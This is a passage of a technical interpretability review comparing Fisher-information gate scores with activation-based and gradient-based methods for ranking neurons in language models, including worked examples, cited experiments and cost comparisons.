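| $z$ | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gate score $G(m)$ | 0.089 | 0.39 | 1.63 | 5.37 | 9.00 |

When the logits change in proportion to the gate, as they do here, the divergence from removal is exactly

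$$\int_0^1 m\, G(m)\, dm .$$

If $G$ were constant, this would be $\tfrac{1}{2}G$, the usual prediction. The trapezoidal rule applied to the five values in the table gives 0.62, close to the true 0.676. The same five gate values give 0.120 for the other neuron, so the two neurons are now ranked correctly. In a real network the logits don't follow a straight line, so the formula is only approximate.

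*Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (Berman, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to single weights. It measures how far removing a weight moves the model by adding up the square root of the Fisher information along the path to zero. For the two neurons above, that distance is 1.47 and 0.48, while the local version, $\sqrt{G}$ at $m = 1$, gives 0.30 and 0.50. The simplest form of the measure, $\sqrt{F_k}\,|w_k|$, ranks weights in the same order as the $w_k^2 F_k$ of Theis and colleagues. On two image datasets, with a fully connected network and a small vision transformer, the paper's family of distance measures beat both weight size and Fisher information alone. Fisher information alone did worse than weight size in three of the four combinations of dataset and network.

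This result is less of a problem for gate scores because removal moves every gate by 1, so a gate score already includes the distance that raw Fisher information leaves out. Berman and colleagues also found that measuring at more points along the path often brought negligible improvement. This may not hold for neurons, since removing a whole neuron is a larger change than removing one weight.

Measuring several gate values for one neuron at a time also takes more computation than removing the neuron and recording the divergence, which is the quantity we wanted. Lowering all the gates in a layer together takes less, because one backward pass per example at each gate value gives every neuron's score. However, each score then describes a model in which the rest of the layer is weaker too. A sensible compromise is to shortlist neurons using their scores at several joint gate values, and then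 remove the shortlisted neurons individually.

The older pruning literature offers other remedies, but they help less here. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) recommends removing weights in small batches and recalculating the scores between batches. Small batches limit how much changes at once, but each neuron still goes from fully present to absent. The paper also suggests adding a penalty on large steps, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w_k^2$, to each weight's score. For gates the step is always 1, so the penalty adds the same constant to every neuron's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) compared neuron rankings in small networks trained on handwritten digits. A second-order approximation consistently beat a first-order one, but did much worse than ranking the neurons by actually removing them.

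Removing a neuron by setting its activation to zero can also push it far outside its normal range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, take pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. They place a neuron's activation on a scale where $+1$ is its value on the original prompt and $-1$ is its value on the partner. If the activation is 3.0 on the original and 2.8 on the partner, zero lies at $-29$ on this scale. Setting the neuron to zero then changes its activation by 15 times the difference between its values on the two prompts. The gate described earlier avoids this problem because it moves an activation to its value on a matched control.

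### Neurons that cancel or reinforce each other

Ranking neurons individually uses only the diagonal of the gates' Fisher matrix and leaves out the off-diagonal entries, which determine whether the effects of two neurons cancel or add up. In the table, $z = 0$ before removal.

| Effects of the two neurons on $z$ | Diagonal prediction | Full-matrix prediction | True divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ and $-1$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
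| $+1$ and $+1$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.434 |

All the neurons in the table have a gate score of 0.25, so the diagonal predicts the same result for both pairs. The full matrix predicts a different result for each pair. Its remaining error, 0.50 against 0.434, comes from the size of the change.

For Llama-3-8B, the full matrix of gates has about $2 \times 10^{11}$ entries and would take 842 gigabytes in single precision. Keeping only interactions within each layer reduces this to 26 gigabytes. But for testing a particular group of neurons $S$, no one has to build the matrix at all. It is enough to store every example's gate gradients, which takes 1.8 gigabytes for 1,000 examples, and then calculate

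$$\text{predicted divergence} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{mean over examples of } \Big(\sum_{j \in S} g_j\Big)^2 .$$

This is a low-rank version of the full matrix, since 1,000 examples give it a rank of at most 1,000. It works well for a group the researcher has already chosen. Using it to search for groups is riskier, because with so many neurons and so few examples, some groups will nearly cancel by chance. The prediction should be checked on new examples.

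Interactions between single weights are harder to account for because there are so many more of them. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, explains that methods that remove several weights at once therefore assume the correlations between them are negligible. As an alternative, Berman and colleagues mention the Kronecker-factored approximation, which represents each layer's block of the Fisher matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices. Singh and Alistarh tested a variant of their method that keeps both interactions and the first-order gradient. With 8,000 samples for each method, it pruned significantly better than the diagonal Fisher. Their method also adjusts the remaining weights after each removal, so interactions may not account for the whole gain.

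Neurons in language models can interact very strongly. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one does almost no damage. Removing all six gives a median divergence of 4.99, which is more than the 3.15 from removing nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers. The extra removals apparently cancel part of the damage.

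A full Fisher matrix wouldn't necessarily reveal such a group. Suppose six neurons each add 1 to $z$, and $z = 6$ with all of them in place. Removing one gives a divergence of 0.0018, and removing all six gives 0.676, about 380 times as much. The diagonal predicts 0.007 for the group, and the full matrix predicts 0.044. Including the interactions brings the prediction closer, but it is still far too low because it relies on derivatives taken where the model is nearly certain.

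Shilov and colleagues found their groups by looking for neurons that repeatedly score highly on the same prompts. For each of 10 million prompts, they scored each neuron by its absolute activation times gradient for the model's most likely next token and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and searched the network for clusters. A neuron needs to stand out only within its own layer and on particular prompts, so this method can find neurons whose average score over the whole dataset is low.

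In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) reports similar redundancy in small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. Some early components had high gradient scores but little effect when removed alone. Removing them together did 14 times the damage expected from the individual removals. Ye treats their high scores as a failure of gradient methods, but the joint removal suggests that the scores reflected a real effect. The study used first-order scores on two simple tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about Fisher information.

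### Compensation by other components

When one part of a model is removed, other parts can also compensate, which researchers call self-repair. The best-known example comes from a task in which the smallest GPT-2 model must decide which of two people received a drink. Three attention heads help it produce the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the gap between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads increase their contribution and make up most of the loss. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

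A gate score cannot detect a backup neuron that is completely dormant. If a neuron's activation is zero, its gate gradient is zero, whether the neuron is useless or would become active if another were removed. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, output derivative and individual removal effect in the intact model. When they do, no score built from those quantities can distinguish them.

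They solve this by measuring each head's removal effect twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed, and ranking heads by the increase. They judged rankings by the probability that a known backup ranks above another head, which is 0.5 by chance. Scores from the intact model reached at most 0.665, and the two-step method reached 0.941. A gradient-based version reached 0.938, which suggests a similar procedure for neurons that would calculate the gate scores, remove the top group, and calculate the scores again. This doubles the work and reveals only backups for the removed group. The figures for attention heads are not an estimate of how well the procedure would work for neurons.

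Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal removes this opposition rather than switching on backups. This matters for Fisher scores because a gate's gradient includes the responses of everything downstream. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to $z$ directly, and a later neuron subtracts 0.8 in response. The net effect is 0.2, so at $p = 0.5$ the gate score is 0.01 instead of 0.25. That score correctly predicts that removing the neuron will do little. But it doesn't show that the neuron contributes little, because the score would rise to 0.25 if the later neuron stopped responding and $p$ stayed the same.

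To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model they identified one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the total effect on the verdict, and set them to several activation values. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the change, and 52 of these worked against the signal. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three activation values predicted the responses at values in between fairly well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91. The experiment provides direct evidence about neurons, although the later components also included parts of attention heads. It covers only one task, and the lines hold only within the neurons' normal range. Setting a neuron to zero can take it outside that range.

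Both accounts are probably partly right. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the backup heads weren't fully dormant before any removal, since they already contributed 0.57 to the logit gap. Their contribution rose to 1.68 afterwards. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the sources of compensation in GPT-2 XL. After they removed ten heads that retrieve the right name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the name opposing it less, and 0.51 came from other components contributing more.

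Compensation may matter less in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, after removing attention heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, but in the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.38 logits of the loss remained. A low score might therefore be a safer reason to dismiss a component in a large model. But the comparison covers only attention heads and a single skill, and even the 12-billion-parameter model made up about a quarter of the loss.

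### Neurons with several functions

Even an accurate gate score doesn't identify what a neuron does. Suppose $z$ is 2 in half of the contexts and $-2$ in the rest. One neuron always adds 1 to $z$, which favours token A. Another moves $z$ away from zero by 1, which makes the model more confident in whichever token it already prefers. Both have a gate score of 0.105, because squaring discards the difference in sign.

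Language models contain entropy neurons, which mainly affect confidence. They change how spread out the token probabilities are, with only a moderate effect on the order of the tokens. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that these neurons also affect whether a model repeats false statements from its prompt. For example, when the prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, the model Phi-1.5 still answered English. It answered Japanese when 12 entropy neurons were set to their average activation.

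The overall effect was small. Phi-1.5 switched to the prompt's answer on 2.5 per cent of the prompts where it had given neither that answer nor the remembered one, compared with 0.3 per cent after changing random neurons. Only 0.4 per cent of the remembered answers switched, compared with 0.2 per cent for random neurons. Still, the same few neurons influence both confidence and copying, so you couldn't tell from a high gate score on factual questions which effect was responsible. Recording the gate gradient separately for each prompt and each possible answer, before squaring and averaging, could help distinguish them.

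### Are neurons a suitable unit?

If neurons have several functions, it may make more sense to score something else, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which are a common choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of learned features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Each latent has its own direction in the model's activation space, and researchers hope it corresponds to one concept.

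The evidence that autoencoder latents work better than neurons is mixed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons described a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder latents did. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. Shilov and colleagues searched much more widely and found thousands of small groups of neurons with recognizable functions, but these groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent. The search may have missed some groups, so these figures don't show that the remaining prompts depend on computations spread over many neurons.

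A selected neuron may also be one of many near-equivalents. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used a sparse classifier to select neurons whose activations predicted wrong answers. Of 22 selections across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that overlapped by 45 to 69 per cent on average (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). A sparse classifier tends to keep an arbitrary member of a correlated group. A Fisher ranking doesn't have this fault, because it scores each neuron separately and can list the whole group, but it still doesn't show that any one of them is the only neuron linked to hallucination.

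Groups of neurons offer a compromise between single neurons and learned directions. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) approximates a layer's activations as a product of two matrices. One matrix defines features as weighted combinations of a few neurons, and the other gives the non-negative amount of each feature at each token. Features for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. This explains how one neuron can serve several related functions. The features steered generated text better than both public sparse autoencoders and the difference between average activations on two kinds of text. They detected concepts about as well as the autoencoders.

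The gate score extends to any of these units. If a feature has activation $f_t$ at position $t$ and adds $f_t d$ to the residual stream, its gate gradient is $\sum_t f_t\,(d \cdot u_t)$, which is the neuron formula with the feature's direction $d$ in place of the output weights. Autoencoders don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so keeping the model's output unchanged requires adding back the reconstruction error, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does. The new scores still describe only the effects of small changes and ignore interactions, and they also depend on which features the autoencoder learned.

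### Fisher Scope: scoring input tokens

Fisher Scope uses Fisher information to rank the tokens in a prompt. It is one of the methods that Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Jacobian Scopes*. The name suggests a neuron score, but the method treats the final hidden state $s$, the vector from which the model calculates its logits, as the parameter. With $W_U$ for the matrix that turns $s$ into logits and $p$ for the vector of token probabilities, the Fisher matrix is

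$$F = W_U^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) W_U .$$

This matrix has only as many rows as $s$ has coordinates, and the formula includes every interaction without sampling outputs. The matrix's leading eigenvector $v$ is the direction in which a small movement of $s$ changes the probabilities most. Fisher Scope scores input token $t$ by $\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert$, where $J_t$ holds the derivatives of $s$ with respect to that token's embedding. One backward pass gives every token's score.

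Liu and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models and two datasets. A higher combined score means a larger fall. With LLaMA-3.2 1B on one dataset, Fisher Scope scored 1.32, input times gradient scored 1.28 and random tokens scored 0.26. Fisher Scope or a related method for measuring confidence significantly beat the best earlier method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were often small, but they're notable because neither method uses the correct answer. Using 256 eigenvectors instead of one improved the results only slightly.

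The same calculation could give neuron scores. For one output position, a neuron's gate score is

$$G_j = \sum_i \lambda_i \left(v_i \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial m_j}\right)^2,$$

where $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $F$. Keeping only the largest eigenvalue would give a lower bound on every neuron's score from one backward pass, with no sampling error. It would also miss any neuron that affects the output only through the other directions, and Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut on input tokens, not on neurons. Fisher Scope also relies on derivatives of the unchanged network, so it has the same difficulty with large changes as the gate score.

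## How do Fisher scores differ from activation-based scores?

Fisher scores require gradients, but many researchers rank neurons by their activations alone. To find the neurons for French, for example, they run the model on French and English text and look for neurons whose activations differ between the two languages. This takes less computation than computing Fisher scores, but it measures only how a neuron responds to its input, not how that response affects the output.

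### Scores computed from activations alone

Let $a_j(x)$ be the activation of neuron $j$ on example $x$, either at the last token or averaged over tokens, and let $\bar a_j$ be its mean over a set of examples. The table lists the common activation-based scores.

| Score | Formula | What puts a neuron at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | $\bar a_j$ on the task data | A large output on the task |
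| Activation frequency | $f_j$, the share of tokens with $a_j > 0$ | Being active often |
| LAPE | $-\sum_\ell q_{j\ell} \log q_{j\ell}$, lowest first | Being active mainly in one language |
| Difference in means | $\lvert \bar a_j^{\text{task}} - \bar a_j^{\text{ref}} \rvert$ | A large shift between two datasets |
| Discriminant ratio | variance between classes / variance within classes | A shift that is large relative to the spread |
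| Probe weight | $\lvert w_j \rvert$ in a linear classifier of the activations | Being useful to the classifier |

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is computed from $f_{j\ell}$, the share of tokens in language $\ell$ on which the neuron is active. Dividing each share by their sum gives proportions $q_{j\ell}$, and LAPE is the entropy of these proportions. If a neuron is active on 30 per cent of French tokens and on 2 per cent of English, German and Chinese tokens, the proportions are 0.83 for French and 0.056 for each of the others, and the entropy is 0.63. A neuron equally active in all four languages would have an entropy of 1.39. But a neuron active on 0.03 per cent of French tokens and 0.002 per cent of the others also scores 0.63. A ranking by LAPE therefore needs a minimum activation frequency, just as a ratio of Fisher scores needs a minimum task score.

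In a SwiGLU block, activation-based scores also depend on how "active" is defined. Flipping the signs of a neuron's linear term and outgoing weights doesn't change the model's function, but if its activation was positive on 30 per cent of tokens, it is then positive on 70 per cent. Counting how often the SiLU term is positive avoids this problem.

The difference in means and the discriminant ratio can rank the same neurons differently. Suppose one neuron averages 2 on French and 0 on English, with a variance of 4 within each language, and another averages 0.2 and 0, with a variance of 0.001. The difference in means ranks the first neuron higher, 2 to 0.2, but the discriminant ratio ranks the second higher, 10 to 0.25, because its activations separate the languages far more reliably. Neither score accounts for outgoing weights, so both identify neurons that detect French well, whether or not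 the model depends on them to produce French.

A neuron's probe weight also depends on the other neurons. If two neurons have identical activations, a classifier with the usual penalty on squared weights gives each about half the weight it would get without the other. Both can then rank below a less informative neuron that has no duplicate.

Several of these scores also change under the rescaling that leaves a SwiGLU model's function intact. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its mean activation and its difference in means ten times larger. A probe then needs only a tenth of the weight on that neuron for the same effect, unless the researcher has first put all activations on a common scale. The discriminant ratio and the gate score stay the same.

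### Scores that combine activations with gradients

Gradient-based scores take into account a neuron's effect on the output. Let $m$ be a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer or the difference between two answers' logits. The simplest such score is activation times gradient, $a_j \, \partial m / \partial a_j$. With a matched control prompt on which the activation is $a_j'$, the score becomes $(a_j - a_j')\, \partial m / \partial a_j$. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that interpretability researchers rediscovered this method and renamed it attribution patching.

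Activation times gradient takes the gradient at a single point, so it has the same weakness as the gate score when the model is confident. Consider again the neuron that adds 6 to $z$, bringing it to 6. For the log-probability of token A, activation times gradient is only 0.015, although removing the neuron lowers that log-probability by 0.69. Integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging the gradient over a path of $n$ steps from the control to the task prompt:

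$$\text{IG}_j = (a_j - a_j')\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\right|_{i}, \qquad \text{Cond}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(a_j^{(i)} - a_j^{(i-1)}\big) \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\right|_{i}.$$

With ten steps from an activation of zero, the first formula gives 0.55 for this neuron, and with more steps it approaches 0.69.

The second formula is conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step. The two formulas differ when an activation changes unevenly along the path. Suppose a neuron stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises to 2, while the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. Integrated gradients gives the neuron a score of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Conductance gives it 0, which is right because the neuron never changed while the output was sensitive to it. *Matryoshka Attribution* gives mathematical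 reasons for preferring conductance, but reports that the two methods agree strongly on its benchmark of attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. When computing gradients, it treats certain quantities as constants, including the attention weights, the normalization factors and the sigmoid inside SiLU. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two terms, as in a SwiGLU block, because activation times gradient would otherwise count the product twice. If $h = uv$, then $u\,\partial h/\partial u + v\,\partial h/\partial v = 2uv$. In their work on neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues prove that with this correction the attributions add up to the output being explained.

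### From signed attribution to the gate score

When $m$ is the log-probability of the output, activation times gradient summed over positions is the gate gradient $g_j$. Signed attribution averages it over examples, and the gate score averages its square:

$$A_j = \text{mean of } g_j, \qquad G_j = \text{mean of } g_j^2 = A_j^2 + \text{Var}(g_j).$$

The two scores therefore give the same information about a neuron's strength when its effect is the same on every example. When the effect varies across examples, the gate score also includes its variance. The table shows the calculation for three neurons on two examples.

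| Neuron | Activation | Gradients | Contributions | Mean activation | $A_j$ | $G_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1, +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Mean activation ranks R first, with P and Q tied. Signed attribution ranks P first, with Q and R tied. The gate score ranks P and Q equal first and R last.

A neuron that always promotes plural verbs would behave like Q. It raises the probability of the right answer in plural sentences and lowers it in singular ones, so in a balanced dataset the two effects cancel. The average is therefore misleading on this dataset, but the gate score correctly reflects that the neuron matters for choosing verbs.

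However, the gate score discards the sign of the contributions. A neuron with contributions of −1 and −1 has the same gate score as P, although weakening it would make the right answers more likely and weakening P would make them less likely. Strengthening every neuron with a high gate score to improve the model's translation would therefore strengthen both. Telling them apart also requires $A_j$, which can be computed from the same gradients.

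R may still matter even though its gradient is zero. The gradient may be zero because R's output vector points in a direction that has no effect, or because the effect has levelled off. In the second case, lowering the activation from 10 to 9 might change nothing, while lowering it to 0 changes a great deal. Integrated gradients can distinguish the two cases, but the gate score and activation times gradient can't.

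If the outputs are sampled from the model itself, the mean log-likelihood gradient is zero for every parameter, so any nonzero value of $A_j$ is sampling noise. With 400 independent samples and a gate score of 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/400} = 0.025$. The noise increases with the gate score, so ranking neurons by the size of $A_j$ is just a much less accurate way to rank them by gate score. A correct answer is therefore needed for a signed attribution but not for the gate score.

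The zero mean is a property of the log-likelihood, so it doesn't apply if $m$ is the difference between the logits of two fixed answers. Using this difference also avoids some of the problems with confident predictions. In the two-token model, the neuron that adds 6 to $z$ gets an attribution of 6 and the neuron that adds 1 gets 1, whatever the value of $p$, while their gate scores rank them in the wrong order. However, the researcher must choose the two answers beforehand, and the attribution doesn't measure effects on other tokens.

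### Information a neuron carries and information the model uses

A neuron carries information about a property such as tense if you can predict a word's tense from the neuron's activation. The model uses that information if changing the activation changes the tense of the model's output. Activation-based scores measure whether a neuron carries information, but they are often cited as evidence that the model uses it.

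Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested how far the two coincide. They worked mainly with a multilingual BERT, a model that fills in words of a sentence, and with 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages. Their neurons are the 768 coordinates of a word's vector after layers 2, 7 and 12, not neurons of the feed-forward block. They ranked them in three ways:

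- by the weights of a linear probe;
- by a Gaussian classifier, which fits bell curves to the activations and adds whichever neuron improves its accuracy most;
- by the difference in means between the values of an attribute, with no classifier at all.

One study first tested neuron rankings in the usual way, by training two types of classifier on only the top-ranked neurons. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, this was a poor test of the rankings, because one classifier with a random or even reversed ranking could beat the other with its own best ranking. The Gaussian classifier often won partly because it memorized which words had which label. Probing accuracy therefore depends on the classifier as much as on the ranking.

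Next, the researchers set neurons to zero, which had surprisingly little effect. In most combinations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in the later layers, without affecting the output. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words or punctuation. So they tried moving the top neurons towards their average for the other value of the attribute, such as from present to past tense, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. They counted a change as successful if the model produced the same word in a different form, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps".

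The table shows the share of successful changes in layer 12 at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of changed neurons in brackets.

| Attribute | Probe weights | Gaussian classifier | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

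The difference in means had done worst in the probing tests, but here it usually achieved more with fewer neurons, and the Gaussian classifier did worst. This is good evidence that a neuron's usefulness to a classifier is a poor guide to its usefulness to the model. It is weaker evidence that the difference in means is a good way to rank neurons, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference, so the ranking automatically selects the neurons that will move furthest. In XLM-R, the other multilingual model that Antverg and Belinkov tried, probe weights did about as well as the difference in means.

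In the experiment, intervening on the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 caused errors on 49 per cent of words. About three quarters of these errors (37 per cent of all words) were the right word in the wrong gender. A gate score resembles the overall error rate, because it rises with any change in the output probabilities. To make it more specific to one attribute, such as tense, one can rescale the probabilities of the two forms, "sleeps" and "slept", to sum to 1 and compute the Fisher information of that choice alone. The score then leaves out a neuron that changes the verb but not its tense.

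### Two rankings of the same neurons

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) directly compares a correlational and a causal ranking of neurons. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues gave five models a short record with a website's domain name and IP address and asked for one of the two. They used ablation to find one to nine attention heads in each model that help to copy the answer. They call each dimension of these heads' outputs a neuron, and they ranked these neurons.

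The causal ranking measures how far the log-probability of the answer's first token falls when a dimension is set to zero. The correlational one is information gain. It sorts a dimension's activations into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin $B$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$ of the prompt:

$$\text{IG}_{\text{info}} = H(Y) - \sum_b P(B = b)\, H(Y \mid B = b),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. This formula involves no output of the model at all. (It has nothing to do with integrated gradients, which shares its initials.)

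To test how well retrieval prompts can be identified from a single dimension, they also trained a detector on the activation of the top causal dimension. The table reports the detector's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random retrieval prompt above a random non-retrieval prompt. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Top dimension in the two rankings | AUC, original data | AUC, independent data |
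|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | identical | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | in different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B | same head, different dimension | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | same head, different dimension | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | same head, different dimension | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The rankings agree on the top dimension in only one of five models, but this is a strict test, since two rankings can share most of their top ten and still disagree about which comes first. The agreement about heads, however, is partly automatic, because Qwen3-8B had only one selected head to choose from.

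Part of the disagreement probably comes from the labels. Kadir and colleagues calculated information gain by contrasting retrieval prompts with arithmetic questions that contain no record, so any dimension that responds to the presence of a domain name can score highly, even if it doesn't help to copy the answer. This is again the problem of unmatched controls, which affects correlational scores more because they depend only on how activations relate to the labels.

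The last column matters most to anyone who wants to use a single neuron as a detector. In Qwen3.5-4B, both rankings chose the same dimension, which separated the original prompts perfectly but did little better than chance on records from another source. Detectors built on the whole selected heads kept an AUC of at least 0.971. Even when a causal and a correlational method agree on a neuron, that doesn't guarantee it represents the same thing on new data. The study ran each model only once, and it covered only parts of attention heads, so it doesn't show how often feed-forward neurons behave this way.

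### Comparisons of attribution methods

Two 2026 papers compare gradient-based rankings of feed-forward neurons. Arora and colleagues used pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, such as "The parent" and "The parents", and measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They ranked the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types. They then kept the top neurons, set all the others to their average activation and tested the result on 40 new pairs. A good set of neurons preserves the original logit difference on its own, and removing the set destroys the difference.

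RelP scored close to perfect on both measures with about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Integrated gradients did worse in almost every setting, although it used ten backward passes and RelP used only one. The choice of unit mattered even more than the choice of method. When the same method ranked coordinates of the block's output instead of neurons, it needed about 100 times as many units. Results for one kind of unit, including those of Antverg and Belinkov, may therefore not hold for another.

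*Matryoshka Attribution* learns its scores by gradient descent. At each training step, it draws a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, replaces the others' activations with those from a control prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Arora and colleagues show that the first step is, on average, a form of integrated gradients. It weights the gradient at a fraction $t$ of the way from control to task by $6t(1-t)$, which is highest halfway and zero at $t = 1$. The gate score takes all its gradients from the unmodified model, which is at $t = 1$ and so contributes nothing to this first step.

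They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with four agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks, which include sums with months, weekdays and hours. Their measure, CPR, is the share of the original logit difference that remains when only some neurons are kept, averaged over sets from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the neurons. The table gives the average for each task type, calculated from their results for individual tasks.

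| Method | Agreement tasks | Arithmetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Activation times gradient | 1.77 | 1.21 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.81 | 1.13 |
| AttnLRP (a relative of RelP) | 1.92 | 1.34 |
| DBM (learned mask) | 6.05 | 3.48 |
| Matryoshka | 6.50 | 5.94 |

Averaging the gradient over ten steps barely improved the results for neurons. This is encouraging for the gate score, which uses the same single-point gradient. The difference was much larger for whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, where plain activation times gradient averaged 0.46 on the benchmark's validation set and integrated gradients averaged 1.30. The rankings that did poorly there differed from the learned ranking mainly on feed-forward blocks rather than attention heads.

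CPR exaggerates the learned scores' large lead. A CPR of 6 means that the reduced model prefers the right answer about six times as strongly as the full model does. This happens when a method keeps the neurons that support the answer and replaces those that oppose it. As *Matryoshka Attribution* acknowledges, CPR doesn't penalize exceeding the full model's preference, and large sets of neurons dominate the average. On a second measure, which counts correct answers and gives small sets more weight, the new method was ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind it, depending on the type of component.

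A gate score would probably do badly on CPR, largely regardless of its accuracy. It ranks neurons that push strongly against the right answer as high as those that push strongly toward it, so it would keep both. A measure that rewards a share close to 1, like the one in the first paper, would penalize this less.

Neither comparison includes a Fisher score or a score from activations alone, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Fisher information worked better than average activation in Theis and colleagues' image network, but changes in activation worked better than gradient size in Qin and colleagues' search for critical units. But most of those units weren't neurons, and the gradient ranking left out the activation that a gate score includes. A fair test would use each method to score the same feed-forward neurons on the same prompts, remove the same number of top-scoring neurons, and compare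 the resulting KL divergence on the task with that on matched controls.

### Cost and choice

The table shows roughly how many passes through the model each method needs for 1,000 examples. For Matryoshka, the number of passes depends on the number of training steps instead, and the table gives the figure used in the paper.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any score from activations alone | 1,000 | 0 |
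| Activation times gradient, RelP or gate score | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Matryoshka | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Removing each neuron of Llama-3-8B in turn | 459 million | 0 |

With frozen weights, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so a gate score requires roughly twice as much computation as a difference in means. The difference in memory matters more in practice, since an activation-based score only needs running totals. For a model that barely fits on the available hardware, memory may determine which score is practical.

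Activation-based scores make the most sense when the activation itself is of interest, for instance when building a detector or describing which languages a neuron responds to. They can also produce a list of candidates for a method that needs more compute, provided the list is long. A neuron with a small activation and large outgoing weights can matter a great deal, and a short list would leave it out.

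When the task has a definite right answer, signed attribution is better for deciding which neurons to strengthen and which to weaken. RelP is a good first choice because it has worked well on feed-forward neurons and takes little compute. If the model is very confident, the logit difference is a safer target than the log-probability.

The gate score is more useful when there is no single right answer, as in open-ended writing, or when the sign of a neuron's effect varies between examples. It also suits choosing which neurons to leave unchanged, since disturbing a neuron can do damage whatever the sign of its effect. Where reference answers exist, it makes sense to record both the mean $A_j$ and the mean square $G_j$ of the gate gradient. The ratio $A_j^2 / G_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 for neuron P and 0 for neuron Q. A low value shows that the neuron's effect depends on the example,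 so the average is not a reliable guide to its sign.

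## What happens when the ranked neurons are changed?

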